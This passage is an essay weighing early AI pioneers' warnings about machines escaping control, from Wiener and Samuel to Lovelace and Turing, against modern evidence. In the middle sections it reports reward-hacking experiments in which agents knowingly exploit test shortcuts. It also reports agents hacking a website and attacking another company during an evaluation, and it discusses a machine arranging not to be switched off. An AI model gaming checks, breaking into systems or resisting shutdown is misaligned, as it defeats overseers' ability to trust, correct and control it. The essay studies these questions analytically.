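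A pioneer's wrong dates can only cancel what his testimony added to the reader's estimate, so no number of them can lower it below the original 10%.

### Did any of them call it imminent?

Some defenders of the pioneers deny that the pioneers have a bad forecasting record. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni reported a survey in which 67.5% of respondents thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away. He described this as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in *MIT Technology Review* with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that people can point to a long-term risk without thinking it is close. They gave Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky as examples, and wrote that "to our knowledge" none of them had ever asserted that superintelligent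 AI was imminent.

This is true of Turing, who allowed a thousand years. It seems true of Wiener, who gave no date, though he said that the machine dominance Butler had foreseen "comes nearer and nearer" as machines improve. It is not true of Good on any ordinary reading. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion was 16 years away, and in 1970 he guessed that the ultraintelligent machine was 24 years away. Both guesses fall within the 25 years that Etzioni treated as foreseeable. Minsky's case is disputed. If the *Life* quotation were accurate, it would refute Dafoe and Russell completely, but in his authenticated statements he spoke of a lifetime or a generation.

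Dafoe and Russell presented all four men as cautious about timing, which made the pioneers' record look better than it was. They didn't need this claim, because they were arguing that a risk can deserve attention even if it is decades away, and Good's wrong dates don't affect that argument.

### Are old warnings a reason for calm?

Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects past scares about new technology, uses the record in the opposite way. It describes Wiener's alarm of 1960 and the headlines it produced, then remarks that his prophecies "didn't come true", like Butler's before him, "but this time - like last time - it is different." The joke fits Wiener, who had conceded that Butler's prediction had not come true but argued that things had changed because machines were now so much more advanced.

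Some of Wiener's predictions failed. He expected automatic factories to cause mass unemployment and "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty", but neither came in the decades after he wrote. Factories did become more automatic, so his prediction was tested, and its failure should lower people's trust in his judgment about society.

His warning about machines that dominate people has had no such test. It was about machines that operate at a much higher level than those of 1960, and these didn't exist for most of the time since then. People would have kept control throughout those decades whether such machines are dangerous or harmless, so the fact that they did has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The wrong dates are a reason to trust the pioneers' forecasts less, but they don't show that the machines are harmless.

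Each decade that passed without a thinking machine made it more reasonable to suspect that nobody would ever build one, or that it would take centuries. Someone in 2000 therefore had a fair reason to be less worried than Good had been in 1962, since a machine that doesn't exist can't escape control. Progress in the past few years has removed most of that reason.

Pessimists Archive has a stronger argument about how readily people raise alarms. Butler worried about machines in 1863, when the most advanced ones ran on steam. If people worry about being replaced whatever the machines of their day can do, a new warning is weak evidence about the new machines. That is a good reason to give a warning less weight, whether it comes from Wiener or the head of an AI company. But like a missed date, it is not evidence of safety.

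A reader of the newsletter replied below the article that Wiener and others of his time had underestimated how complex the task was, and that people had never been close to achieving it before, "but we are now." Whether people are close now depends on what today's machines can do, and Wiener's failed predictions don't help to judge that.

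## How much does it matter that they never saw a modern system?

The most advanced machine Wiener discussed in any detail played draughts. He died in 1964, more than half a century before the first large language models, so a sceptic may reasonably ask why anyone should consult him about them.

Wiener had raised the same doubt about Samuel Butler. In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he advised readers not to take Butler's foresight "too seriously", because nobody in Butler's time could have understood how automata behave. He called Butler's statements "incisive figures of speech" rather than scientific remarks. By the same reasoning, someone in 2026 could call Wiener's own statements figures of speech.

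Butler relied mainly on an analogy between machines and living species, while Wiener gave reasons for his worries. A reader can check whether each reason would still hold if machines turned out very different from the ones Wiener knew. This makes him a better test case than Turing, who hardly argued for his remarks about control.

### Wiener's argument of 1960

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless people have put it in. People who believe this, he wrote, often conclude that they can always step in and change what a machine is doing. He thought this conclusion was wrong too, and he began his argument with how machines learn.

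A simple game-playing program scores every possible move, giving points for factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also periodically reviews past games, works out which weighting of those factors would have matched the games it won, and uses the new weights from then on. The programmer wrote the procedure for changing the weights but did not choose the weights, so the program's strategy can surprise him.

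Wiener then allowed that people may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but he warned that the machine might act too fast for them to understand it in time. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because his body doesn't tell him what position it is in. An off switch, like the patient's muscles, is useful only to someone who knows when to use it.

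The last part of the argument is about goals. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, so a machine for fighting one would have to learn from a war game, with rules for who wins. If those rules differ from what the country wants, Wiener wrote, the machine may well find a policy that would "win a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything else, including national survival. He also wrote that a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

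Wiener found the same danger in old stories about magic. The sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

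This conclusion depends on the points about both speed and goals. A badly stated goal does limited harm if someone notices and stops the machine in time, and a machine too fast to stop is much less worrying if its goal is right.

### What had Wiener seen?

Wiener's main example of a learning machine was Samuel's draughts program. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (preface dated 1963), he cited Samuel's 1959 paper as evidence that such machines existed, and defined a learning system as one that adjusts its responses to do better by some criterion of merit. In draughts the criterion is winning, which is all anybody wants from the program. Wiener worried about using the same method on tasks where nobody can write down exactly what counts as success.

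Wiener sometimes made too much of the example. In 1960 he reported that a draughts program could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, and concluded that such machines "most definitely escape" from their makers' complete control. But a programmer can lose to a program at draughts and still control it, as Samuel could have switched his off mid-game. By 1964 Wiener was also telling a version in which the machine beat its inventor only until the inventor "learned a little more about checkers".

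In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Hubert Dreyfus (1965) made a more damaging charge, that Wiener had believed inflated accounts of a chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw. In 1958 the three admitted that the program was not fully debugged but described it as good in the opening. The next year Wiener told a meeting of philosophers in New York that chess machines could answer a master's moves with the textbook replies until some point in the middle game. Dreyfus wrote that the claim about the opening had strengthened Wiener's optimism. In October 1960 the program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

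The mathematician Seymour Papert (1968) defended Wiener in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, pointing out that Dreyfus had left out Wiener's next sentence, which said that when chess machines go wrong they "will go very wrong and commit absurdities". Wiener had been contrasting weak chess programs with strong draughts programs. Papert was right about the omission, and Dreyfus gave no evidence of where Wiener had got his information.

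Even so, Wiener probably did overrate the chess programs. He said in *Science* that they played "a fair amateur game", while Dreyfus reported five years later that none could play even amateur chess. Papert gleefully noted that a program beat Dreyfus himself soon afterwards. Papert also called the episode unimportant because Wiener was "not a leader in programmed Artificial Intelligence". This protects the field's reputation but damages Wiener's, because it implies that he was describing other people's programs as an outsider.

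Wiener's mistake about chess is a reason to distrust his judgment of how good the machines of his day were, but it does little to weaken his 1960 argument. His point about learning rested mostly on draughts, and even Dreyfus accepted that Samuel's draughts program had beaten a former Connecticut champion. The 1960 argument also makes a point about goals, which doesn't depend on machines being good at chess.

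### Did Wiener change his mind?

Wiener's alarm rose and fell. In 1949 he wrote an essay for *The New York Times* that went unpublished for six decades. In an excerpt printed by Vice, he warned that every degree of independence people give a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes".

A few years later Wiener was much calmer. In his essay "The Future of Automatic Machinery", he wrote that the dangers of the machine came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than from an independent will. Commenting on that essay, Samuel (1981) dated this complacency to 1952 and attributed it to Wiener's belief that computers would always be far simpler than brains, partly because their components were so much bulkier. Samuel thought Wiener's later fears were largely unjustified, but in drafts of the same comments he wrote that Wiener would have been far more afraid if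 he had foreseen the chips of 1981.

Wiener's ignorance of later machines is at least as good a reason to discount his reassurances as his warnings, though sceptics usually cite such ignorance to discount pioneers' warnings. He was calm in 1952 because of hardware limits, most of which engineers have since removed.

By 1960 Wiener was alarmed again. In February 1964, less than a month before he died, he gave an interview to *U.S. News & World Report*, published as *Machines Smarter Than Men?* Asked whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger, but that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". He said robots taking over the earth was science fiction unless people decided to leave everything to the machines. He did not expect machines to learn more than people for a long time, "if ever".

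Quotations from Wiener can therefore make him sound as if he predicted a machine rebellion or merely criticized lazy managers, depending on the year. But he kept the argument about goals throughout. In the book where he played down Butler in 1954, he also retold *The Monkey's Paw* and warned that a machine that learns will "in no way be obliged" to make the decisions people would have made. In the 1964 interview he said that a war computer with the wrong criterion could "win the war technically and destroy everything". The argument doesn't require the machine to have a will of its own, so he could hold it whether or not he thought machines would ever have one.

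### Which premises depend on the machine?

Wiener told *U.S. News* that there were no experts in atomic war, because an expert is someone with experience and nobody had any. By that standard, he was not an expert on very capable machines either. His inexperience matters more for some premises than for others.

| Wiener's premise | Does it depend on the kind of machine? | How it looks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
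| Machines find strategies their makers did not foresee | Yes, they have to be able to learn | Today's systems learn far more than Samuel's did |
| Machines act too fast for people to step in | Yes, and also on how people use them | True of some uses and false of others |
| The goal people state may differ from the goal they want | No | True of any instruction |
| Where the two differ, the machine will follow the stated goal | Partly, since a machine might work out what people meant | Open to experiment |
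| Complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together | Yes | Untested |

The premise that a stated goal may not be the one we want is about people, who are bad at putting into words everything they care about. In 1954 Wiener extended it beyond computers, describing armies, corporations and government offices as machines made of flesh and blood. He said that they too would give wrong answers to people who asked the wrong questions.

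This premise would hold despite almost any mistake about technology, because a badly chosen goal is just as bad whatever hardware the machine uses. Wiener made at least one large mistake of this kind. In 1964 he had a hunch that within about ten years engineers would be storing computer memory in substances related to genes, which did not happen.

Wiener's ignorance of modern systems matters more for the premise that a machine will follow the goal as stated. The spirits in his stories follow instructions literally, as did the computers he knew. A modern language model is trained on vast amounts of human writing and can usually infer what someone meant by a clumsy request. If it acted on that meaning, a small mistake in wording would do little harm, and Wiener's warning would apply only to an older kind of machine.

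### Do today's systems follow the stated goal?

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for shortcuts that satisfy "the formal requirements of a task while violating its intended objective" (*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, 2026). Wiener's example of a machine that wins a war game on points closely fits that definition.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The researchers asked seven AI agents, which are models that can write and run programs by themselves, to build programs that predict a value for each row of a table. An agent could check its attempts against a public test any number of times. The researchers then ran its final program on a second, hidden test. Each table contained a shortcut that would raise the score on the public test but be useless on the hidden one.

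In one task, each row belonged to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the value to predict was

value = learnable pattern + the entity's own offset + noise

The offset was unrelated to the other data in the row, so no legitimate method could predict it for a new entity. But the public test used the same entities as the training data, so an agent could get an excellent public score by writing a program that looked up each entity's earlier values. This didn't help on the hidden test, where all the entities were new.

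The researchers planned 180 runs for each agent, with ten repeats of each combination of three kinds of task, three table sizes and two sets of instructions. They used two AI models as judges and checked the judges' verdicts against human ones. On average, the judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, with rates from 20.8% for one agent to 76.1% for another. A third AI judge, unrelated to any of the agents, classed 59.5% of runs overall as reward hacking.

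In half of the runs, the researchers asked for a high score without mentioning whether the method had to be valid. An agent that took the shortcut in those runs was arguably following its instructions literally, which is the failure Wiener described. In the other half, the researchers added a rule warning against this kind of shortcut, and the rate of shortcut-taking fell from 60.2% to 54.0%.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. For six of the seven agents, the records showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the runs that both judges classed as reward hacking. The agents often named the shortcut or questioned the method and used it anyway.

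This supports Wiener's warning but not his account of the cause. He blamed incomplete communication between people and machine about the purpose, and proposed getting the purpose right at the start. Prasad and colleagues told the agents in words what they wanted, and more than half of the runs still went wrong. A possible explanation is that people put a purpose into a modern system twice, once when developers train it by rewarding certain results and again when a user writes an instruction. A correct instruction may not undo what training rewarded.

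A comparison of two related models gives this explanation some support. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing, reports a benchmark in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, while a version that its developers had trained further by rewarding successful answers did so 13.9% of the time. The survey treats the comparison as suggestive and warns against pooling rates from different tests. If the explanation is right, whether a machine follows the stated goal depends heavily on how developers made it, which Wiener could not have known.

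The tendency is also far from universal. Agents did not take the shortcut in 42.9% of the *BAITBENCH* runs. When a table contained no pattern and the honest answer was to say so, the judges classed only 16.3% of runs as reward hacking. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) tested newer models and found that some, including Claude Fable 5, still exploited loopholes, but that GPT models rarely did and no model did so on a set of competition mathematics problems. Prasad and colleagues built their tables to tempt the agents, so their experiments can't show how often the problem arises in ordinary work.

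Something similar has happened outside such purpose-built tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that when OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a security evaluation, they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how they would be scored, rather than to steal the answers.

The *BAITBENCH* results are still far from a catastrophe. The researchers had a hidden test and enough time to judge what was happening, and the only harm was some bad predictions about made-up data. The results confirm the part of Wiener's argument about goals, but they don't test the part about people being unable to step in.

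### Is the fit only hindsight?

A critic could say that anyone who already knows about reward hacking will find it in the sorcerer's apprentice, much as believers find modern wars in the verses of Nostradamus. Wiener published a great deal, and people quote the sentences that have aged well. Choosing among one man's sentences can mislead readers in the same way as choosing among founders. People don't quote his hunch about genes, or his protest in the early 1950s that no era was in sight in which machines would translate languages and transcribe speech without human help. Samuel thought that protest too hasty, and machines now do both every day.

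Many old quotations are too vague to test, including Turing's sentence about control, which describes no mechanism that anyone could build and examine. But Wiener's claim about goals was specific enough to test. He described a machine that learns by a criterion different from what people want, and so produces a result that is good by that criterion but bad by people's own standards. Researchers can build that situation, and Prasad and colleagues did, though they weren't setting out to test Wiener. If their agents had almost always ignored the shortcuts, or had stopped using them when told to, the experiment would have counted heavily against applying his warning to modern systems. So the match between his warning and their results doesn't come only from generous reading, although his claim wasn't a daring one, since storytellers had known for centuries that wishes go wrong.

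Wiener's claim that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together is much weaker. He supported it with the example of the clever Greek slave who must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. That is an analogy, like Butler's, and it may not apply to machines, because a slave has interests of his own before anyone buys him and a machine might have none. Yet he relied on it when he moved from discussing machines that do the wrong thing to discussing machines that dominate people.

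## Do sceptics who quote pioneers stand on firmer ground?

Sceptics about AI risk mostly quote Ada Lovelace, who wrote that Babbage's engine could not originate anything, and Arthur Samuel, who wrote that a machine puts out only what people have put in. Only Samuel was discussing whether machines might get out of control, though both statements sound reassuring.

### What Lovelace was describing

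Babbage designed the Analytical Engine to be controlled by punched cards, an idea he borrowed from the Jacquard loom, where cards control the pattern in the cloth. Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator* (1843), explained that the cards fixed the operations and the numbers were entered separately. She saw that such a machine need not be limited to numbers. If someone could express the rules of harmony in a suitable form, it might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music".

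Sceptics quote a passage from Note G, the last of Ada Lovelace's seven notes on the Analytical Engine. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Lovelace was talking about knowing a method, not the answer. She stressed that nobody needed to have worked out a formula beforehand, as long as somebody knew the series of operations. One of her examples was the moon's orbit. Astronomers had calculated about 295 numbers describing how other bodies disturb it, and their results agreed exactly on only 101. She expected the engine to eliminate calculation errors, so it could tell people things they didn't know, but it could not find a method that nobody had given it.

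Lovelace was carefully describing one machine. She did not say that no later machine could originate anything, and the passage is not about control. She had even less to observe than Wiener did. Nobody built a full-scale engine, so her notes are still the fullest account of its advanced capabilities, according to *Lovelace and Babbage and the creation of the 1843 "Notes"*.

Lovelace did see that a machine can do exactly what people tell it and still produce a bad result. Even if the mechanism never made a mistake, she conceded, "the cards may give it wrong orders". She thought this less likely than errors in the hand calculations that Babbage's earlier machine required.

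### Turing's replies

Turing answered "Lady Lovelace's Objection" in his 1950 paper. He began by agreeing with Douglas Hartree, who had quoted Lovelace in 1949 and added that her words did not rule out equipment that would "think for itself". Turing then argued that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough speed and storage it could imitate any other digital computer. If any of them could originate things, the Engine could too.

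He then took up variants of the objection. One was that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain his own original work did not grow out of what he had been taught. Another was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he worked out what to expect in a "hurried, slipshod fashion".

The second reply is a weak defence of machine originality. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* calls it peculiar to turn Lovelace's point about originating into one about surprise. Milk can surprise a cook by boiling over without originating anything. Turing expected critics to say that his surprises reflected no credit on the machine.

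Surprise matters much more for control, because a person surprised by a machine did not foresee what it would do. Turing attributed the belief that machines can't surprise us to the false assumption that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. Someone can know the rules of chess, for example, without knowing how to win. Turing had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. Although a person had written every instruction in it, he defied anyone to predict its answer to a new number by studying its earlier answers.

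Turing's best reply to Lovelace was about machines that learn. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, though the teacher might still predict its behaviour to some extent. Someone can know how to train a machine without knowing the method it ends up using, whereas Lovelace's engine could do nothing until somebody knew the method.

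### Samuel's answer to Wiener

In May 1960 Wiener rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it, citing Samuel's draughts program as evidence. Samuel replied in *Science* that September and reaffirmed the belief. He knew the program better than anyone, since he had written it and it had learned to beat him. He also worked for IBM, which had a commercial reason to calm the public. Two years later, still at IBM, he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in an article on automation.

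Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* contains the core of his reply. Samuel argued that a machine does nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed, so any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these under rules the programmer specified. He concluded that the machine has no will, and wrote that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

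Most of this is reasonable, and nothing suggests that Samuel's draughts program wanted to humiliate him. But to conclude that machines are no threat, Samuel also had to assume that people who instruct a machine have foreseen what it will do and can stop it if they don't like the result. That assumption is doubtful, because he did not choose the adjustments that made his own program better at draughts than he was.

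The problem with Samuel's statement is that "put in" can mean two things. If the words cover everything that follows from the instructions, the statement is true of his program, but also of every other program, including one that wrecks a power grid, so it can't help anyone tell a safe machine from a dangerous one. If they cover only what the programmer knowingly chose, the statement would be reassuring, but it is false of a program that finds better moves than its programmer can.

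Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are also compatible with much of what people now fear. A machine told to keep a factory running, and left to find ways of doing so, might adopt the subsidiary aim of preventing anyone from switching the factory off. It would not need a will of its own, and on Samuel's account the aim would still derive from the programmer's intentions. Good's 1970 example of a machine that arranges not to be turned off fits this description.

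Wiener's argument about badly stated purposes doesn't depend on the machine having a will, so he didn't have to choose between believing in magic and denying that humans have a will.

Samuel's reasoning also makes his lack of worry weaker evidence. He relied on a feature of every programmed machine, so he would probably have said the same thing about a dangerous one. Suppose, to invent numbers again, that he had a 0.8 chance of dismissing the danger if the risk is serious and a 0.9 chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.89, which lowers an estimate of 10% to about 9%, while the typical unworried founder's view would lower it to about 7%.

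### Samuel's second look

In 1981 Samuel sent the mathematician P. R. Masani comments on an early essay by Wiener and told him it had been hard to write a satisfactory review while disagreeing with Wiener so much. In the surviving drafts, Samuel accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". Samuel had left IBM long before and was writing from Stanford, so IBM's interests don't explain why he still held this view.

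His reason was that computers had contributed so much to human progress. That is a reply to someone who thought computers would do no good, but not to Wiener's warning about machines operating at a much higher level, because no such machine existed in 1981.

Samuel also conceded that the gap between machines and brains, which had reassured Wiener in the early essay, had narrowed, and that computers would "invade many of the domains" Wiener had considered closed to them. He was right about that, and he predicted what machines would be able to do better than Wiener did. But he endorsed Wiener's old conclusion that the danger did not come from machines with an independent will.

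This was consistent, because Samuel's argument had never depended on machines being simple. But it means no improvement in machines could have changed his mind, which is another reason to treat his calm as weak evidence about more capable machines.

His fairer complaint was that people who shared Wiener's outlook were "flaying the computer for man's failings". Wiener partly agreed, and had said in 1964 that the danger was essentially intellectual laziness. But laziness about supervising machines is a reason to expect people to lose control of them.

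### How today's sceptics quote them

Sceptics trim quotations too. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, a reprint of the Pessimists Archive article, ends Samuel's sentence after "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In *Science* he continued, "barring of course, an infrequent case of malfunctioning". He probably meant faults in the equipment, so the exception is small, but it matters to readers who want to know whether machines are safe. Like PauseAI's cut to Turing's sentence about control, this cut makes a qualified statement sound absolute.

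Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist, puts Lovelace's passage about originating at the top of *Critical AI*, her page on critical AI literacy at olivia.science. She quotes it accurately and tells readers that Lovelace was talking about the Analytical Engine. She leaves out the sentences just before it, in which Lovelace warned that people tend first to overrate a new subject and then, in reaction, to undervalue it. Halpern's *No Ghost in the Machine*, subtitled "Artificial intelligence isn't as intelligent as you think", includes that warning even though it applies to sceptics as well as enthusiasts.

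Applying Lovelace's description to machines she never saw is a more serious problem. According to a passage in The American Scholar, a computer still does only "whatever we know how to order it to do", through elementary operations on 1s and 0s. People know how to make a computer perform those operations, but they don't know which sequence of them will produce a good translation or a new proof, so they train a model until it can produce one.

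spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026) enlists other founders. Its writer, Norman Lewis, points out that the 1955 Dartmouth proposal asked whether machines could "simulate" intelligence. He infers that its authors, who included McCarthy, Minsky and Shannon, did not equate simulating an ability with having it. That is a lot to infer from one verb. Lewis himself notes that the proposal also asked how machines might improve themselves. McCarthy later thought a machine that did so in ways nobody understood might be dangerous, so he is an odd witness to call against the fear of losing control.

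Lewis was responding to a *Financial Times* report that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government health-service website and gone undetected for months. He thinks it is contradictory to say that an agent works independently and also on human instructions, and he blames human stupidity instead. This is Samuel's argument, and it has the same gap. We may be able to work out whom to blame from the instructions, but they don't show that anybody was in control. The people responsible for an agent can't stop it if they don't know that it has broken into a website.

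Emily Bender, another sceptic, is more consistent because she doesn't treat the founders as authorities. She calls "artificial intelligence" a marketing term even in the Dartmouth proposal, which Lewis reads as modest. She also regards the proposal's claim that machines can simulate every feature of intelligence as an unfounded assumption.

The biographer Walter Isaacson invokes Lovelace for another purpose, to argue that humans need to control AI. He discussed his *New York Times article* about her and this need on WNYC's *What Ada Lovelace Knew About AI* in October 2026. In the Hoover Institution's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026), he worries that AI companies are putting their talent into agents that leave people out. His position is closer to Wiener's than to Samuel's, because nobody would need to argue for keeping machines under control if they could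 do only what people knew how to order.

Lovelace and Samuel are no fairer a sample than Turing, Wiener and Good. Lovelace was among the founders who said nothing about control, so Samuel is the main sceptical witness. Sceptics could also cite Shannon's reassurance of 1989 and the half of the 1972 poll's respondents who called the risk of a takeover negligible, but they would have to mention that the other half did not.

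The people who said that machines only follow orders may not all have reached that view independently. Hartree had quoted Lovelace two years before he told BBC listeners that a computer follows its instructions blindly. By the time Samuel defended the idea in 1960, it was common opinion.

### Can machines originate anything?

Lovelace wrote that the engine had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". Today's machines have that power, for example in the study of how many steps a calculation needs.

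A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns in the obvious way takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about *n* to the power 2.81, and by 2024 others had reduced the power to about 2.371. The lowest power that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

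In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is 9/4. For *n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the obvious method takes a trillion operations. An exponent of 9/4 reduces that to about a billion, and an exponent of 2 would have reduced it to a hundred million.

Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how the proof rules out any exponent below 9/4. The proof starts from the assumption that some method achieves a lower exponent. Such a method could repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate result limits how efficient these networks can become, and repeated compression would break that limit, so no such method exists.

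OpenAI formalised the value of the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Several mathematicians have also found their own proofs that 9/4 is achievable, which OpenAI first showed in October. Shpilka (2026) wrote up that half of the result for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

Nobody put this answer into the machine, because nobody had it, and many experts expected a different one. Lovelace's engine would have needed someone to specify the operations leading to the proof, and nobody knew those either. A sceptic can reply that the model was recombining human mathematics from its training. But mathematicians also build on what others have taught them, as Turing suggested with his remark about seeds, so this objection would disqualify most of them too.

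The proof does not show that the machine has a will. Mathematicians had been asking about the exponent for more than fifty years, and a system can find a new answer to someone else's question without purposes of its own. The proof also does nothing by itself, so it is no evidence that machines will escape control.

Sceptics can even take some encouragement from it. Lean can check a proof that no person managed to find, which gives people a way to supervise a machine that is better than they are at the task. OpenAI's withdrawal of three other manuscripts in October, after a sign error came to light, shows why such checking matters. But mathematics is unusually easy to supervise because people can check a proof before they rely on it. When an agent breaks into a website, the damage is done before anyone looks.

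The proof does remove one reason for calm. It shows that machines can go beyond what people already knew, so their makers can no longer reasonably hope to anticipate everything they do.

### Do the two sides cancel out?

Treated only as opinions, Wiener's worry and Samuel's dismissal nearly cancel. On the earlier numbers, the likelihood ratios are 1.5 for Wiener's worry and 0.89 for Samuel's dismissal, which together raise an estimate of 10% to about 13%. But a sceptic could say that Wiener was as determined to worry as Samuel was to reassure. If Wiener had a 0.9 chance of worrying when the risk is serious and a 0.8 chance when it is not, the two opinions cancel exactly and the estimate stays at 10%.

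Wiener's argument has held up better than Samuel's. Samuel may still be right that machines have no will, since nobody has shown otherwise. But he also argued that we need not fear machines because people write their instructions. That was plausible for a program that weighed a few dozen features of a draughts board, because its author could inspect every weight, but it is much less plausible for a model with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. The experiments on reward hacking support Wiener's point that a machine may pursue the stated goal at the expense of the intended one.

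The failure of Samuel's argument removes one reason for thinking AI safe, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous, and sceptics have better reasons than his. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue that the usual fear contains a contradiction, because it involves a machine with powerful general intelligence that can't see when following an order literally has become absurd. A truly general intelligence, they write, would step back and question the order. They think today's language models can't do this, and that recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, therefore show the limits of the models' intelligence rather than a rebellion.

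This is a serious argument about modern systems, and it doesn't depend on what any founder believed. But it is less reassuring than its title suggests. Whether or not anyone calls it rogue, a machine that keeps following a plan after the plan has stopped making sense is very close to what Wiener feared.

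## Does the testimony add anything once the arguments can be checked?

Wiener and Samuel both published their reasons, so readers can judge them for themselves. In his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky argued that someone who fully understands an argument has very little to learn from knowing who made it. He was applying an idea from probability theory, where one fact screens off another if the second adds little or nothing once the first is known.

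### How an argument can replace its author

In Yudkowsky's example, a garden sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the path beside it is slippery 90% of the time while it runs and never otherwise. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery path at 9%. Once they know the sprinkler is running, they should put it at 90% whether or not they know it is night, because night affects the path only through the sprinkler.

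Expert opinion works in roughly the same way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts believe it because they have met those arguments. So for someone who knows the arguments too,

P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

where P means probability and the bar means "given". In terms of the likelihood ratio, once the argument is fixed, the expert is as likely to believe the claim if it is false as if it is true. His belief then has a ratio of 1.

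On the invented numbers used earlier, a reader who learns only that Wiener worried should raise her estimate from 10% to 14%. If she instead reads his 1960 argument about badly stated goals without knowing who wrote it, and it raises her estimate to 30%, she should stay at 30% when she learns that he was the author. If she also multiplied her odds by 1.5 for his testimony, she would reach 39%, but she would be counting the same reasons twice.

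The rule applies equally to sceptics. Samuel's phrase "put in" has two meanings, and his skill as a programmer can't repair the argument that uses it. Good's reputation can't fill the gap in his argument for an intelligence explosion either.

Unlike Wiener, Turing gave very little argument for his claim about control. Readers have almost nothing to check in place of his authority, so the fact that he believed the claim keeps whatever small value it had as evidence. People who quote him on this point are relying on authority much more than people who quote Wiener.

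### What a reader can't check

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can eliminate reliance on authority. A good authority is more likely to know of evidence against a claim, and may judge a step in an argument using intuitions that took thirty years to acquire. Yudkowsky would therefore give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself.

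In a comment below the essay, the economist Robin Hanson added that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them. Wiener had spent years studying how systems control themselves, and he can't have put everything he learned into one article. If we give that unstated experience a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the reader who reached 30% should go up to 32%.

An argument makes its author's testimony redundant only for a reader who can judge the argument as well as the author could. A well-informed reader in 2026 can judge Wiener's worry about machines pursuing the wrong goals better than he could, because she can look at experiments on reward hacking that he could only imagine. But most readers can't tell whether a particular experiment is good evidence about the next generation of machines.

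People who check the arguments may also overestimate how much they understand. Another commenter, writing in 2024, observed that popular cranks often win debates against experts because audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical arguments. A partial check may also miss a single flaw that can ruin an argument. Yudkowsky himself said that on global warming, people who tried to check all the evidence would do worse than people who tried to choose the right authority.

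Laypeople therefore still need testimony about AI risk. But they can now get it from people who have worked with modern systems, so the founders' testimony may be redundant.

### Three winners of the Turing Award

In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

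Bengio said in November 2026 that "we're racing towards huge dangers" (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). Hinton briefed American senators that September. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes Hinton's warning that an AI system "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". Hinton said such systems' main concern at present is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". His argument is very close to Wiener's.

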